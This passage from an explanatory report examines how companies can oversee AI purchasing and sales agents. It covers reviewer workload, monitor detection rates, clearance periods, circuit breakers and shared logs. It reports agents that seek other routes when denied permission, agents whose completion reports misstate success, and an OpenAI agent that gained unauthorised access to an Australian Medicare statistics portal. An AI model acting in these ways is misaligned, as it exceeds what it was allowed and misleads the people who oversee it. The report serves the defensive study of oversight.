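Better displays don't necessarily make human reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

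Supervision can still prevent harm that the supervisor doesn't fully understand. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied website designs that manipulate users, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people fell for the designs less often when supervising an agent than when browsing alone, even though they reported noticing fewer of them. They often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected.

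*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. A credit manager who would have to explain an €8,000 loss might read more carefully than a paid tester, but might also stop reading after the hundredth order of the week.

### The load from three companies' rules

The following illustration uses invented figures. Three companies handle 5,000 shared transactions a day. Each company's rule sends 2% of them to its own reviewer, and each review takes three minutes. The work comes to:

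$$5{,}000\times0.02\times3=300\text{ reviews},\qquad 300\times3\text{ minutes}=15\text{ hours}$$

If the companies' flags are independent, the share of transactions that at least one company stops is:

$$1-(1-0.02)^3\approx0.059$$

About 5.9% of transactions, or 294 a day, have to wait, although each company's rule flags only 2%. About 288 of these need a decision from one person, and 6 need decisions from two people. If all three companies flagged the same transactions, only 100 would wait, but the companies would still carry out 300 reviews. A fourth company with the same rule would raise the review work to 20 hours and the share of transactions that wait to 7.8%.

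Three minutes may not be enough to find a subtle mistake. If each review took ten minutes, the same rules would require 50 hours of work a day.

The benefit depends on two things, whether the rules flag the bad orders and whether the reviewers notice what is wrong with them:

$$\text{share of bad orders stopped}=\text{share flagged}\times\text{share noticed}$$

Suppose 50 of the 5,000 orders are bad. The rules flag 30 of them, and reviewers notice the problem in 40% of those, so they stop 12 bad orders and 38 go through. If the companies then spend another 15 hours to double the number of reviews, the rules might flag 40 bad orders. But if overworked reviewers notice the problem in only 25% of those, they stop 10, two fewer than before.

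*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates reviewers who tire and finds that fewer approval prompts help only if the remaining ones concern the actions that matter. The simulation relies on an assumption about how quickly people tire, so it can't show how many prompts a real manager can handle.

An agent's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. At 5,000 transactions a day, that difference would mean 480 more reviews daily, which would take 24 hours at three minutes each.

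Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company should slow its agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also suggest putting known errors into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch, which is a far better test than an approval rate.

Small tests give only rough estimates, though. If reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that their true detection rate is between about 19% and 64%. When orders go to another company, the manufacturer also has to make sure that if its manager approves a planted order for 120 drums, the order can't reach the supplier's warehouse.

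### Controls to use beside review

Six other controls can reduce the number of prior reviews or limit the damage when a reviewer misses something.

| Control | Errors it catches | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents restate the terms | The two sides understand the order differently | An extra exchange and a common format | Both agents make the same mistake, or the agreed terms are themselves unwise |
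| Automated checks | Breaches that software can recognise | Maintaining the rules and handling false alarms | The order is harmful in a way nobody described to the software |
| Clearance period | Anything a principal notices before the deadline | Delay, and stock or lorries held in reserve | Nobody looks, or the effect is immediate |
| Random sampling | Mistakes that recur | A fixed number of reviews a day | The mistake is rare and expensive |
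| Circuit breaker | Sudden bursts of unusual activity | Good orders stop along with bad ones | One bad order looks normal |
| Signed logs that companies can join | Faults and responsibility, after the event | Shared identifiers, storage and some loss of secrecy | A company doesn't take part, or the harm is already permanent |

### Before the order takes effect

Suppose the manufacturer wants twelve 200-litre drums, but the supplier's agent has interpreted the request as twelve 20-litre drums. If both agents state the total litres before committing, one writes 2,400 and the other 240, and software can stop the order because the figures differ, without having to determine which is right. Reid and colleagues note that such an exchange also gives people something to review and monitor.

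Each agent has to produce the statement from its own record. If the sales agent copies the purchasing agent's message, the two statements will always match. The method also fails when both agents run on the same underlying model and misread an ambiguous term in the same way. It would not have helped with the server purchase under an outdated limit either, because both agents could have restated the price correctly.

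Automated checks would have helped there if they had used the current limit. Where fixed rules aren't enough, companies can use a second model, but its error rates matter as much as a person's.

*CURA* (2026) tests a monitor that watches agents operating a computer. It detected 42.3% of failures and raised false alarms in 6.6% of runs that had no failure. In the illustration above, with 50 bad orders among 5,000, a monitor with those rates would flag about 21 bad orders and 327 good ones. A person would need more than 17 hours to review all 348, which is longer than the original 15.

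*CURA* also shows why a company needs a check outside the agent. The agents' reports that they had finished were a poor sign of whether they had succeeded. A stronger model, brought in when the monitor raised an alarm, turned 23 of 70 failures into successes.

Frequent blocking doesn't prove that a check works either. One system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) blocked at least one command in 86.8% of the tasks in one test set, but it blocked the command that caused the harm in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks. A supplier who hears that a customer's software "stops hundreds of actions a day" should ask how many of those actions would have caused harm.

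For one group in Yan's study, a model sent all seven excessive actions to a person for review, and people still approved 46% of them. Software should therefore refuse clear violations, such as an order to a banned supplier, without leaving the decision to a person. It should also block other routes to the same result, because *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents look for alternatives when denied permission.

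### While the order can still be cancelled

A clearance period between agreeing a deal and carrying it out gives people time to find mistakes that no rule anticipated. If a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent agree on an order on Monday afternoon and the supplier won't ship before Tuesday afternoon, the buyer's purchasing manager can review it alongside the day's other orders and cancel any that look wrong. The manager might notice that two of the company's agents have bought the same solvent, which can't be seen from either order alone.

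*Shall We Approve?* provides some evidence that undoing mistakes is useful. It tested coding agents on a file system that let them reverse their changes, and nobody approved their commands. The agents reversed something in 66 of 102 dangerous runs. Three of those 66 runs ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs without a reversal.

The contrast is large, but the researchers didn't assign the reversals at random, and an agent that recognises a problem may handle the rest of the task better. Restoring files on one computer is also much easier than undoing an order. If a haulier has turned away another job to take a booking, cancelling the booking doesn't bring that job back.

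The delay ties up the supplier's stock even when nobody cancels. With a 24-hour period, a supplier that sells €160,000 of goods a day keeps about that much stock reserved. The buyer can also use the delay to shop around. If the manufacturer orders the solvent for €8,400 and an hour later a competitor offers it for €7,900, the manufacturer can cancel an order that contained no mistake. A cancellation fee would discourage this, but it would also discourage managers from cancelling when they are unsure whether something is wrong.

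A clearance period protects confidential data only if it comes before the transfer. The manufacturer's system can hold the accounts for an hour before sending them to the supplier, but nobody can undo the disclosure afterwards.

### Across many orders

Sampling makes sense when one mistake is cheap and the same mistake is likely to recur. Suppose 1% of orders are bad and a manager checks 50 random orders a day, which takes two and a half hours at three minutes each. The chance that the day's sample contains at least one bad order is:

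$$1-0.99^{50}\approx39\%$$

But a manager who notices only 40% of bad orders has about an 18% chance of finding one that day, and a 63% chance over five days. The manufacturer would probably find the fault within a couple of weeks, after hundreds of bad orders had gone through. That delay may be tolerable for cleaning fluid in the wrong size of bottle, but not for hazardous cargo.

Sampling also helps people keep the skills they need to oversee the agent, which is why Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people. A credit manager who hasn't judged an application for a year will be of little help when the agent escalates a difficult one.

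A circuit breaker reacts much faster because it counts events instead of judging them. Suppose a faulty purchasing agent places an €8,000 order every ten seconds, and the manufacturer's software pauses it after 40 orders in an hour. The pause comes in under seven minutes, but by then the agent has ordered €320,000 of goods. If orders also have to wait through a clearance period before they ship, the manufacturer can cancel them in that time.

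Claude Code has a small circuit breaker of this kind. According to Anthropic, it goes back to asking the user if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Other designs slow the agent down before stopping it.

It is useful for a shared platform to be able to pause both companies' agents in an emergency, but if the threshold for a pause is too low, an ordinary busy period could halt trade. A rival might also trigger a pause deliberately.

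### Joining the companies' logs

When the haulier sends a lorry for solvent that the supplier never released, each company's log covers only part of what happened. The haulier's log contains booking 5521, the supplier's contains a refusal of credit for order 17, and neither contains the other's number. Investigators can't tell from these two logs alone whether the booking came before the refusal, or even whether both concerned the same drums.

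Reid and colleagues would connect such records using a shared identity scheme, a tamper-evident log and each company's signature on its own part. The companies also need a common transaction number and reasonably accurate clocks. If a person reviewed the order, a record such as CHAP's could show which version they saw.

Joined logs help companies allocate losses and repair faulty rules, but Reid and colleagues point out that harm can come from many individually reasonable actions with no decisive mistake among them. The wasted lorry is such a case. Better records wouldn't reveal a decisive mistake, so the companies would still need a contract to decide who pays.

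Sharing full logs also conflicts with confidentiality, because a log could show the haulier what the manufacturer paid for the solvent. The companies can at first share only the transaction number, times and digests, and disclose the contents if a dispute arises.

### What happened after an agent entered a Medicare portal

Records help only if someone examines them in time and tells the people affected. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It reached public and non-public files, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The Australian prime minister said there was no evidence it had reached individuals' Medicare details.

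Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the discovery on 11 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, a month later.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the access | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies Services Australia | 84 |
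| 15 September | Services Australia reports it to the national cyber security centre | 89 |

*OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the access during a review of earlier training and evaluation work, prompted by its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

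A duty to notify within 24 hours would have removed most of the 30 days between discovery and notice, but Services Australia would still have learned of the access 55 days after it happened. To shorten the 54 days before discovery, OpenAI would have needed to check its agents' activity continuously, or the portal's own monitoring would have had to detect the access. According to Mynavi News, the Australian government has set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, why nobody detected it.

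This case involved no commercial order and no agreement between the two sides about what the agent could do, but the same sequence could follow if a purchasing agent sent a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor. The agent's company might find the message in its log eight weeks later and report it honestly, but by then the competitor could have used the prices in several bids.
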